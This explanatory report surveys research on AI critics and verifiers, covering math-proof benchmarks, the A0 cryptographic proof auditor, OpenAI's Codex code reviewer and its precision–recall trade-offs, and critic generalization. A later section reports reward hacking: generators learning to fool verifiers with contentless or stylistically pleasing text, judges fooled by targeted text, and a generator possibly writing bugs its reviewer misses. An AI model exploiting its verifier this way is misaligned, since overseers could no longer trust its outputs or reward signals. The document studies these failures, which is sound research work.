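Huang and colleagues reviewed proofs that human graders had given full marks but a model had rejected. In eight of the ten cases they examined for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the model had found a critical error that the graders had missed. GPT-5 had found critical errors in nine of 20 cases and minor ones in another nine. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. The samples are small, and the reviewers were judging their own method, which looks better if the graders were wrong. But the pattern suggests that an incomplete record of errors harms the best critics most, because more of their supposed false alarms are real errors.

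*AdvancedMathBench* mostly accepts this drawback. Its meta-verifier must treat the expert record as the truth. If a critic finds a real flaw in a proof that experts marked as sound, it therefore gets a reward of 0, whereas endorsing the proof would have got it 1. In a proof with a recorded fatal error, reporting an additional real flaw before that error can lower the reward from 1 to 0.75. However, experts did not have to list flaws after the first fatal error, so the meta-verifier does not count these as false alarms if the text of the proof supports them.

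The researchers tried to make the record complete from the start. Annotators had to read the whole proof, record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error and refer uncertain cases for discussion. They could also consult critiques written by models, but were told not to trust them by default. These critiques may help an expert find an error they would have missed, but they can also bias the expert's judgment. In the Google DeepMind experiments, for example, people relied too much on AI verdicts.

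The repaired proofs produced the largest gain in the test, but they are less reliable than the rest of the record because models approved them instead of experts. On the benchmark, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each accepted more than a quarter of flawed proofs. Most repairs are probably sound, since they follow an expert's corrections. But if a repair introduces an error that the approving models miss, the proof enters the training data as sound, and training rewards the verifier for endorsing it.

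Unrecorded errors are easier to handle when the record is used only to measure a verifier. Barkallah and colleagues built a test from 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later disclosed. The papers may contain other errors, so the researchers report complaints that match no known error as an upper limit on false alarms. Training can't leave open whether an unmatched complaint is correct, because every critique needs a reward.

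### A0: a record that experts keep revising

*Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* (Mai, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) presents A0, a system that audits cryptographic proofs. Such a proof typically shows that anyone who could break an encryption scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Software auditors can often confirm a suspected flaw by making the program crash, but for a proof, someone has to judge whether the assumptions, the steps of the argument and the probability bounds hold.

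The reward in A0 depends on three documents, which Mai and colleagues call books:

- The audit playbook guides the search for flaws.
- The answerbook lists the reference flaws for each case.
- The grading playbook sets out how to assign credit.

A0's answerbook, grading playbook and audit playbook have version numbers, and experts revise them when they settle a case that the books don't cover. For example, suppose an agent reports that a proof uses a random value twice where the argument requires two independent values, and this flaw is not in the answerbook. *AdvancedMathBench* would count the report as a false alarm. In A0, an expert could confirm the flaw and add it to the answerbook, so that later reports of it earn credit. If the objection were mistaken, the expert could add a rule to the grading playbook that denies credit for similar objections. If agents kept missing this kind of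 flaw, an expert could add an instruction to the audit playbook to look for it.

Revising the answerbook handles overlooked flaws better than keeping it fixed, but only if someone reports them and an expert has time to check. Revisions also make systems harder to compare. If most additions come from one system's confirmed reports, that system's recall will rise even if it gets no better at finding flaws, and a rival that finds different flaws will look worse. A fair comparison would need proofs whose reference flaws come from neither system's reports.

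Mai and colleagues describe A0 as, to their knowledge, the first proof auditor with an explicit reward specification that experts revise through feedback. The paper's abstract describes people revising the books, but no training of model weights. A new audit playbook can still change how an agent searches, because the agent reads it as instructions. The abstract also gives no figures for flaws found or false alarms, and no before-and-after comparison like the one the Shanghai team published, so for now A0 is a proposal for how to maintain a reward.

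## OpenAI's Codex code reviewer: accepting missed bugs to avoid false alarms

False alarms do little harm in a system that searches for a proof, because a rejected proof only goes back for revision. In ordinary programming, a person has to read each objection and work out whether it is true. OpenAI designed its later code reviewer to avoid wasting that person's time. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI trained it as part of training two Codex models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It comments on pull requests, sets of changes that a programmer or a coding agent proposes to a project.

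Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's Codex code reviewer, deliberately accepted lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. They argue that programmers will bypass a slow or noisy reviewer, even if it could catch many bugs.

### When a comment is worth making

Their rule compares the expected benefit of a comment with its expected cost:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

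Programmers pay the cost of checking whether or not the comment is right. The cost of a false alarm comes on top, for example when someone "repairs" code that worked. Writing *P* for the chance that the comment is right, *S* for the cost saved, *V* for the cost of checking and *F* for the cost of a false alarm, a comment is worth making when:

*PS* − *V* − (1 − *P*)*F* > 0

Collecting the terms with *P* gives *P*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, and therefore:

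*P* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*)

Suppose checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm adds another 10 minutes. The last column shows how many false alarms the benefit of finding one real problem can offset.

| Suspected problem | Minutes saved if real | Chance needed | False alarms per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious bug | 60 | 15/70 = 21% | 3.7 |
| Trivial bug | 10 | 15/20 = 75% | 0.3 |
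| Typo in a note | 3 | 15/13 = 115% | none |

Reporting a serious bug saves 55 minutes, after subtracting the time spent checking it, and a false alarm wastes 15. The reviewer can therefore raise up to about 3.7 false alarms per serious bug before it wastes more time than it saves. It should never mention the typo, even if it is certain the typo is there. Trębacz and colleagues make the same point about correct but stylistic comments. CriticGPT's search, by contrast, gave every reported problem the same bonus, however serious it was.

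The harm from a false alarm probably isn't fixed, however. If programmers start to skim the comments after a run of bad ones, each further false alarm also makes them more likely to miss later, correct comments. Raising *F* from 10 to 30 minutes lifts the thresholds to 39% for the serious bug and 88% for the trivial one.

Precision also falls as bugs get rarer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six models on short functions and estimated that 88% of the functions they rejected would be defective if 30% of all functions were, but only 65% if 10% were. The same reviewer could therefore meet the 75% threshold in a project with many bugs but not in one with few, even if it named the right fault whenever it rejected defective code.

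Trębacz and colleagues present the formula as a description of what they want from a comment and call their chosen balance an "opinionated guess". They don't say whether they used the formula itself as a training reward.

### What context, execution and training added

Most earlier reviewers received only the diff (the lines a pull request changes) and perhaps a little surrounding code. Suppose a change makes a function return an empty list instead of raising an error. The diff looks harmless, but another file may rely on the error to stop a payment. A reviewer with access to the whole repository can find that file, and one that can execute code can run the payment test. According to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the Codex reviewer has both abilities.

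To test the code reviewer, OpenAI had experienced software engineers rate comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. Repository access and code execution helped it both catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Dedicated training then made its comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

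CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code reviews, got a similar result when it tried GPT-5-Codex in its own product. The model made about 32% fewer comments than GPT-5, with about 35% higher precision. Together, these figures suggest that it made about 8% fewer correct comments (0.68 × 1.35 ≈ 0.92). If half of GPT-5's comments were correct, GPT-5-Codex made less than half as many wrong ones. On 25 hard pull requests, GPT-5-Codex scored 64% and GPT-5 scored 60%, so there was no sign that it missed more of the important bugs, although the test was small.

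Precision figures like these depend on people judging the comments correctly. Trębacz and colleagues found this hard even for experienced engineers, because they were reviewing code they did not own or maintain. In a November 2025 talk, Trębacz described dismissing Codex's comments on her own code, then finding after an hour of investigation that Codex was right. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, the estimated share of rejections that would hit correct code, at a 10% defect rate, fell from 59% to 35% when the researchers adjudicated the labels.

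### Steering the reviewer with instructions

Developers can change the balance between precision and recall without retraining the model. Trębacz and colleagues gave reviewers guidelines that ranged from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing "as many findings as possible". With broader instructions, the reviewer caught more real bugs but also raised more spurious issues. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, even though both had repository access.

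Projects can set their own guidelines in a file called AGENTS.md. In July 2026, OpenAI extended this to specific review rules. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of renaming a notification inside Codex. The change would break another OpenAI service that listens for the old name, but it looks like routine cleanup because the notification is labeled "experimental", and the new code compiles. The reviewer's rule is to look for such changes.

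With rules of this kind, the reviewer found 98% of the violations it should have reported, compared with 58.3% without them. The gain shows how much a reviewer misses when it doesn't know a project's conventions, more than how well it finds bugs in general. OpenAI also tested changes that looked suspicious but were safe, but didn't publish a false-alarm rate for them. Srikanth reports that broad rules easily created noise, while a few narrow rules that also described the safe alternative worked better.

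A reviewer can be too selective. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI reviewers on the instruction files that projects write for coding agents. Codex caught the smallest share of the problems that human reviewers had raised, and 141 of its 446 reviews were short dismissals that did not engage with the instructions. OpenCode and Claude wrote longer, substantive reviews but still caught less than 4% of those problems.

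### Should a training reward be oversensitive?

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains Codex to write code. Automated checks score the code during training, and Trębacz and colleagues want these reward models to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive. The checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer has to infer what the programmer intended. Trębacz and colleagues therefore warn that a single verifier used for both training and review could fail at both.

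Elasky and colleagues gave a reason to tolerate false alarms in training, which is that rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. Whether this is harmless depends on which correct answers the verifier rejects. Imagine two verifiers that both reject about 40% of correct programs and accept 10% of wrong ones. The first raises its false alarms at random. The second accepts every correct program that checks its input for missing values, but rejects 95% of those that don't, even when no value can be missing. About 42% of the correct programs lack the check. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, the average rewards are:

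| Program | Random false alarms | Systematic false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with the needless check | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Correct, without it | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Random false alarms slow the generator's training, but the reward still favors correct code. Systematic false alarms about a missing check train the generator to add that check everywhere. They also give a correct program without the check a lower reward than a wrong program.

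Some evidence suggests that real false alarms are closer to the systematic kind. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, a second review overturned only 28 of 167 rejections of programs labelled correct. Some of those programs may have had real defects that the labels missed, but if the objections had been mostly random, many more should have disappeared. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found that models frequently reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make them even more critical.

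Trębacz and colleagues warn that a generator trained too hard to maximise its reward model's scores may write overly cautious or stylised code. An oversensitive reward seems safest when it penalises code for failing tests or violating known requirements, and riskiest when it penalises code for not matching a model's preferences. OpenAI has not published a comparison of generators trained with sensitive and selective rewards, so the size of the effect is unclear.

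There is still a good case for using separate verifiers for code review and training. The user-facing reviewer should not report a serious bug if it is only 15% sure the bug is real. But if its output were also used as the training reward, leaving out the bug would count as approving the code, and the generator would learn to treat bugs as acceptable when they are hard to confirm.

### Comments that led to an edit

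By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people.

An edit following a Codex comment is weak evidence that the comment was right. If we nevertheless count every comment followed by an edit as correct and every other comment as a false alarm, Codex raises about 1.2 false alarms for each real problem on its own code. Given the figures in the first table, that rate would be well worth accepting for serious bugs but far too high for trivial ones.

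Authors may change working code because it is easier than arguing with a reviewer. Coding agents are especially compliant. In an experiment in *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet received GitHub Copilot's reviews of five pull requests that contained none of the rule violations under study. Both models edited the code in 12 of 15 runs, though a few of the edits may have been improvements, since Copilot's comments were about code quality. This compliance matters for OpenAI's figures because authors often used Codex to make the changes suggested in Codex's reviews.

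Edits are also getting easier to make. Cursor, which makes a rival reviewer called Bugbot, now has agents write a fix for each problem Bugbot reports, and programmers merge more than 35% of these fixes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex and found that the presence of a code suggestion best predicted whether developers resolved a comment. This may be partly because comments with code suggestions are better, but a ready-made fix is also easy to accept without much thought.

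A comment can be correct even if it doesn't lead to an edit. Cynthia and colleagues read discussions of 470 unresolved comments and found that the two most common reasons for leaving them unresolved were that the suggestion was incorrect and that the developer had made the design choice on purpose. A developer can also agree with a comment and postpone the work. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people care less about polishing code they did not write.

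Edits also can't reveal the bugs the reviewer missed. On these, Trębacz and colleagues report only that fewer merged pull requests needed bug fixes later, and they give no figure. They worry that teams will treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety. This mistake does more harm when the reviewer leaves out doubtful bugs.

### How other developers filter and count

Other companies and researchers have published figures for similar reviewers. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao used a language model to judge whether programmers had addressed each comment by the time they merged a public pull request. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit reviews that developers had responded to. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer the company uses on nearly all its own pull requests.

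| Reviewer | What was counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Comments followed by an edit | 52.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Positive reactions, among all reactions | over 80% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Comments addressed before merging | 45% | Zhao |
| Bugbot | Comments addressed before merging | 78% | Zhao |
| CodeRabbit | Comments addressed before merging | 49% | Zhao |
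| CodeRabbit | Reviews accepted, among those with a response | 36% | *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* |
| Claude Code | Findings marked incorrect | under 1% | Anthropic |

Codex looks good if one counts reactions but mediocre if one counts edits. Engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it wrong, so Anthropic's figure doesn't mean that 99% of findings were correct. Zhao, who works for Cursor, counts every unaddressed comment as a false positive. That standard is too harsh, but it applies equally to all the products.

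Bugbot's history is more informative than its rank, because Cursor tracked both the number of comments and whether they were resolved. Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* reports that the average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7 between July 2025 and January 2026, while the share that code authors resolved rose from 52% to over 70%. Resolved bugs therefore rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 per review, while unresolved ones stayed at about 0.2. If resolution is a fair guide to which reports were correct, Bugbot caught more than twice as many bugs per review with almost no extra false alarms. But Cursor had used the resolution rate to select changes to Bugbot over 40 experiments, so some of the rise may come from comments that are easier to act on.

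The first released version of Bugbot reviewed each diff eight times, with the parts in a different order each time. It dropped any bug that only one pass had reported and had a second model check the rest. Pessimistic verification, by contrast, rejects a proof if even one pass objects. In the earlier example with eight independent passes over a proof, requiring two objections instead of one would lower the share of flawed proofs rejected from 98% to 89%, and the share of sound proofs rejected from 34% to 6%.

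Cursor later replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides where to look. The agent was too cautious about flagging problems, so the developers had to tell it to flag anything suspicious. So the right instruction depends on the system as well as on what users want.

Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system with up to seven specialised reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates and doubtful findings. The company got the most value from telling reviewers what not to report, such as theoretical risks that need unlikely conditions. The system averaged 1.2 findings per review over 131,246 reviews. It can block a change, but it is biased towards approval, so a single warning does not block one. Engineers overrode the system on 0.6% of changes. This low rate is weak evidence that the blocks were accurate, because engineers had no reason to override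 a review that had approved their change.

### When the reviewer is also the author

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that Codex had reviewed 54.1% of the public Codex-written pull requests with an identifiable AI review. At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it, as separate tasks.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how much reasoning the reviewer needs. They had GPT-5.1-Codex look for known bugs in OpenAI's own code with different token budgets. An earlier review model had reported these bugs, and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens needed to write the code, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious bugs. This supports the idea that finding a fault can take fewer tokens than writing correct code, since the reviewer needs only one good guess about what might break. But recall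 was lower on Codex-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster as the budget shrank.

One explanation is that a quick review misses the same mistakes the model missed while writing the code, and only a longer check exposes them. Kirchner and colleagues suspected something similar when their generator learned to fool a verifier of its own size. Another explanation is that Codex had already run tests and fixed its obvious bugs, so the remaining ones were harder for any reviewer to find. Testing another developer's model on the same code at each budget would help distinguish these explanations. If that model's recall fell equally fast on both kinds of code, the weakness would probably be specific to Codex.

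In either case, a team that cuts the reviewer's budget to save money will lose the most recall on model-written code, which people are least likely to have read closely. The test may also understate the problem, because an earlier model from the same developer had already caught every bug in it. The test therefore includes no bugs that all versions of the reviewer miss.

Trębacz and colleagues also check whether the generator is learning to write code its reviewer won't flag. They compare how often the reviewer finds actionable problems in Codex-written and human-written pull requests, and conclude that it remains similarly effective on both. The published edit rates are poor evidence for this conclusion. If Codex learned to write one kind of bug in a way the reviewer missed, the reviewer would make fewer comments, but the share of its remaining comments that led to edits might not change.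 The share of pull requests with comments would fall, but it would also fall if Codex simply wrote better code. Distinguishing these two explanations requires data on bugs found without the reviewer's help, such as those that cause failures after release.

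## How trained critics do on errors unlike those in their training

OpenAI tested its code reviewer only on bugs that an earlier model had found. Most tests of critics are similarly limited to errors that come from the same source as the training data or that some person or model has already spotted. But critics are most useful when an answer looks right despite containing a kind of error their developers didn't foresee.

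*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to say which country won the most silver medals. In the medal table, the number of gold medals for the Soviet Union, 7, had asterisks around it. The model mistook these for silver medals and named the Soviet Union. Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked this answer, went through the silver medals country by country and endorsed every figure. But the Soviet Union had won only 3 silver medals, and Sweden had won the most, with 4. Claude found the mistake only when the researchers also gave it the correct final answer.

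### What a fair test needs

To find out whether critic training helps with errors unlike those in the training data, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the training, because a difference in size or age can otherwise look like an effect of training. The test should use wrong answers that have convinced a competent reader and that come from sources that contributed nothing to the critic's training data. It should also include sound answers, and credit the critic with finding an error only if it names the real flaw.

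Earlier tests met some of these conditions. CriticGPT found convincing errors in answers that a contractor had judged "flawless", but the researchers didn't run an untrained critic on the same answers. SPC's test on DeltaBench used work by unfamiliar authors, included sound steps and compared the critic with an untrained model, but nobody had selected the errors for being convincing. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer had lower recall on model-written code than on human code, but they didn't test an untrained reviewer either.

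*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets suitable for testing critics on unfamiliar errors. They cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, and contain both sound and flawed solutions that experts have checked. In one part of the programming set, the critic has to explain what is wrong with an argument that reaches the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason, so it can't pass by guessing the verdict. However, Recchia and colleagues tested eight general models from 2024 and 2025, so their results don't show what critic training adds.

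### Learning from natural or planted errors

Yang, Zhu and colleagues came closer to a fair test, although they didn't select errors for being convincing either. They studied answers that cite the wrong value from a table or leave out a row. They trained two critics from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model.

The first critic learned from natural errors, which Qwen3-8B made while answering questions about tables in the WTQ dataset. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled each passage of the answers as sound or flawed. The researchers fine-tuned the critic on 2,000 labelled passages, then trained it with GRPO on another 5,712, rewarding correct verdicts.

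The second critic learned from planted errors. A program took answers with correct final results and created a mismatch between each answer and its table, usually by editing the table (for example, swapping two values or deleting a row). The researchers kept a case only if the change led Qwen3-8B to a different final answer.

The test had 3,600 passages, half of them sound, by three author models on three datasets. Two of the authors and two of the datasets were new to the critics. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall:

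F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The untrained model scored 69.5 overall, and the critic trained on natural errors scored 78.2. That critic improved on every dataset, whichever model wrote the answers. The critic trained on planted errors improved most when its training had included either the dataset or the model that wrote the answers. It got worse on FinQA, which contains financial tables, and on answers by Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't reason at length before answering.

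Yang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the second critic learned quirks of the planted errors. This is plausible because real misreadings are caused by confusing features, such as asterisks around a number or two similar columns, while a program that plants errors swaps values without regard to these features.

Part of the difference may come from the labels, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled both the first critic's training data and the test data, and it had the correct answers when labelling the test. The first critic could have scored higher by learning Claude's habits as a judge, whereas the second critic learned from the program's labels. Human annotators agreed with about 93% of a sample of Claude's test labels, so the labels were good, but Claude's habits could still explain some of the difference.

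The F1 scores are also a poor measure of false alarms. A critic that objected to every passage would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 66.7, close to the untrained model's score. The trained critic's score of 78.2 could mean that it catches 70% of errors and flags 9% of sound passages, or that it catches 90% and flags 40%. If only 5% of passages had errors, its precision would be 29% in the first case and 11% in the second.

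The researchers then used the critic trained on natural errors to guide the three author models as they wrote. When the critic flagged a passage, the author model rewrote it, up to eight times. The table shows the share of answers with a table-reading error before and after revision.

| Author model | WTQ (familiar) | TableBench (new) | FinQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (familiar) | 14.0% → 10.1% | 10.6% → 9.3% | 33.6% → 31.2% |
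| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to Qwen 7B (new) | 46.0% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 32.5% | 43.9% → 34.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout (new) | 46.5% → 36.9% | 38.5% → 33.9% | 30.7% → 28.7% |

The critic removed between a fifth and a third of the errors on the familiar dataset, but only 7% to 21% on FinQA. Switching to answers from a new model made less difference, and the largest reductions were for the distilled DeepSeek model, which was not used in the critic's training. The critic's skill thus seems to depend more on the kind of table than on which model wrote the answer.

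But some errors may remain because the author model keeps repeating them, rather than because the critic misses them. Even when Claude was the critic and had the correct answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on FinQA, compared with 1.8 on WTQ. The researchers also didn't repeat this experiment with the untrained critic, so it can't show how much of the reduction came from training.

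### Mistakes in real peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well training on planted errors prepares a model for natural ones. They trained verifiers to read a peer review of a scientific paper and decide whether it contains a claim that the paper doesn't support. For example, a reviewer may complain that the paper lacks a comparison it actually contains.

Lin and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite sentences in human reviews to contain an error, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison. They then fine-tuned three Qwen models as verifiers on the original and altered reviews. When other models planted the errors in the test, the largest verifier's F1 changed by no more than about two points. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to recognise unsupported claims and not Qwen3-32B's style.

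For the natural test, two experts read 1,161 unaltered reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference and compared them with the papers. They found an unsupported claim in 20 reviews (1.7%). The fine-tuned models had trained only on planted errors in reviews from a different conference. The false-alarm counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 sound reviews | Precision |
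|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted only | 14 | 388 (34.0%) | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 16 | 264 (23.1%) | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted only | 19 | 337 (29.5%) | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 252 (22.1%) | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted only | 17 | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |

Fine-tuning reduced false alarms for both Qwen models without lowering recall, so it did more than make them less likely to object. The reduction is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The recall figures are much less certain. Qwen3-32B's rise from 95% to 100% reflects a single review out of 20, and a verifier that catches 86% of such errors would still have a 5% chance of catching all 20.

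Some of the 20 catches may also have been accidental, because the verifier got credit for flagging a review even if it objected to the wrong sentence. It flagged 22% of the sound reviews. If it had flagged reviews with errors equally often for unrelated reasons, it would have caught about four of the 20 without noticing the real mistake.

Fine-tuning had appeared to help more in the planted test, which used altered reviews from the same conference. The published scores imply that Qwen3-32B without fine-tuning caught 61% of the errors and flagged 36% of the sound reviews, and that after fine-tuning on the other conference's reviews it caught 85% and flagged 13%. False alarms therefore fell by about 23 percentage points in the planted test but only 7 in the natural one.

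One likely reason is that the researchers built the planted data only from reviews whose main points agreed with the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the assessment. Ordinary reviews are more varied. Some quote an exaggerated claim from the paper under review, and the verifier counted the exaggeration as the reviewer's error.

The natural errors were easier for untrained Qwen3-32B to catch than the planted ones. Mahmud found the reverse for hardware code, where reviewers missed more real bugs than artificial ones. The natural errors may have been easier because the test included them only if one of the experts had noticed them, which favours conspicuous mistakes.

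Claude Opus 4.7 was far more precise than the fine-tuned models. Replacing it with the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B would catch three more errors but add 249 false alarms, or 83 for each extra error. Lin and colleagues propose using their verifier to narrow 1,161 reviews to 272, which a person or a stronger model would then check. A person could recover all 20 errors this way. If Claude did the second check, it might again dismiss the three errors it had missed, unless a narrower question made them easier to see.

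Errors that the experts overlooked can't explain most of the false alarms. The researchers separately examined 200 cases that their verifier had flagged in a larger set of NeurIPS reviews and confirmed only 11.

### Why natural errors are hard to score

Lin and colleagues could count false alarms because experts had read every review in the test. Other tests with natural errors rely on a list of known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 scientific papers with 91 errors that their authors acknowledged. GPT-4.1 compares each flaw a model reports with this list, and any flaw not on it lowers the model's precision.

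This kind of precision counts only criticisms that match an acknowledged error, so, as the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) warns, it is not the share of criticisms that are true. If a critic reports ten flaws in a paper with one acknowledged error, and finds that error and three other real ones, its precision is 10%, although 40% of its criticisms are right.

Recall is easier to interpret, at least for known errors. On the mathematics papers that Barkallah and colleagues collected, both methods they tested missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. Both also reported several flaws per paper that matched no known error.

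Planting errors makes recall easy to measure, but the result may not apply to natural errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark with 100 errors planted in ten papers and acknowledges that nobody knows how well they represent natural ones. It suggests weighting each type of planted error by how often that type occurs in a random sample of papers. This would correct for an unrealistic mix of types, but not for planted errors that are easier to spot than natural ones of the same type.

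*To Err Is Human* (2025) uses both natural and planted errors. To estimate precision, the team judged 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers. To estimate recall, they planted 90 errors in versions of five papers that team members had co-written. Authors know where their own papers are vulnerable, so they can plant plausible errors. But because precision was measured on natural errors and recall on planted ones, the two figures don't show how many more false alarms the checker would raise for each additional natural error it found.

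### Text that only looks like a good answer

The table-reading mistakes and the faulty reviews were not produced to fool a critic, but a generator trained against a verifier can learn to write whatever the verifier accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifiers that supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Most of these verifiers give only a verdict or score, but a generator can learn to exploit a critic in the same way when the critic's endorsement serves as a reward.

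One study tested a verifier on answers from generators of different strength. As the generators got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. This suggests that a verifier's recall on one generator's mistakes can be far higher than its recall on a stronger generator's mistakes. The verifier also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, where people most need help, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

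Other studies gave verifiers text that contained no answer. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted such text 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and OpenAI's o1 6%. These models are old, so the rates are out of date, but size alone did not prevent the error. When researchers chose the text to fool a particular judge, acceptance exceeded 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, which Gupta and Joshi call an upper bound. Under more realistic conditions, judges based on Llama accepted 27.5% to 58% of such cases, and those based on Qwen and Gemma accepted at most 23%.

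Simple patterns fooled generative verifiers in up to 78% of cases, including verifiers fine-tuned for the task, so special training didn't reliably help. Verifiers that output only a number were robust to the same patterns, but the GenRM experiments showed that this doesn't make them better at finding errors in real solutions.

A verifier can also favour the style of a real attempt. In one study, researchers trained a generator to earn high scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When they rephrased the generator's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so that part of the gain apparently came from wording rather than better reasoning.

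Retraining judges on known examples of misleading text has helped. In one study, it cut the mean number of wrong acceptances during a generator's training from 655 to 42 across ten runs, although a few very bad runs had inflated the first figure (the medians were 168 and 40). It also prevented all eight collapses in which the generator had stopped solving problems and learned to exploit the judge. But the protection only partly transferred to new misleading text. When the researchers searched again for text that would fool the retrained judges, the judges still accepted between 8.75% and 31% of it.

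Another study reduced acceptance of contentless text to 0.1% by training a judge on incomplete answers labelled as wrong. It tested the judge only on a fixed set of examples, not against a generator that could adapt. For both defences, it would also be important to know whether the retrained judges reject sound answers more often.

Asking several judges helps less than it might seem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were worth only about two independent votes. A standard formula shows what this means. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *ρ* between their errors, then:

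effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Nine judges count for only two independent votes when the correlation between them, *ρ*, is about 0.44, and a hundred would count for only about 2.3. In the same study, more sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Moshkov and colleagues may have encountered the same correlation between judges when three outside models gave their system's olympiad proofs the same inflated total score as the system's own verifiers did.

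### General models that look for flaws

Contentless text is a crude test because a careful reader would never accept it. A detailed, fluent argument that is wrong is harder to reject. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested whether models reject such arguments, using 21 AI-written proofs for FirstProof, a set of research problems. Experts had found 11 of the proofs sound and 10 flawed. A model got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also identified a faulty step.

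None of the methods involved additional training. Two had a model check the whole proof at once, and another had it check one sentence at a time. In Sun's own procedure, the model writes out each step in more detail and lists the outside results it relies on. It accepts a step only if it can support each of these results with a proof or a precise source, and it checks any apparent flaw a second time before rejecting the proof. The table shows averages over three runs.

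| Method | Flawed proofs missed, of 10 | Sound proofs rejected, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's procedure | 0 | 3.0 |

The flawed proofs that passed a whole-proof check were written confidently. According to Sun, they presented false mathematics that the model didn't know in a rigorous format. The first three methods repeatedly accepted one of these proofs. Sun's procedure caught it, plausibly because it is hard to find a source that supports a false theorem, however well the proof reads.

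The procedure caught one more flawed proof than sentence-by-sentence checking but also rejected one more sound proof, so both methods judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly. If the same rates held when 5% of proofs were flawed, each extra flawed proof caught would come with about 17 extra false alarms. But a difference of one proof would change that figure completely. The false alarms mostly involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof assumed that a group was linear, as experts in that field do, but the model applied the general definition and rejected the proof.

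Sun also asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find any flaws or significant gaps in each proof, instead of asking whether the proof was correct. The model judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects it may have learned from online discussions of these problems, since FirstProof is public. The sample is also so small that a model with 90% accuracy would have an 11% chance of a perfect score.

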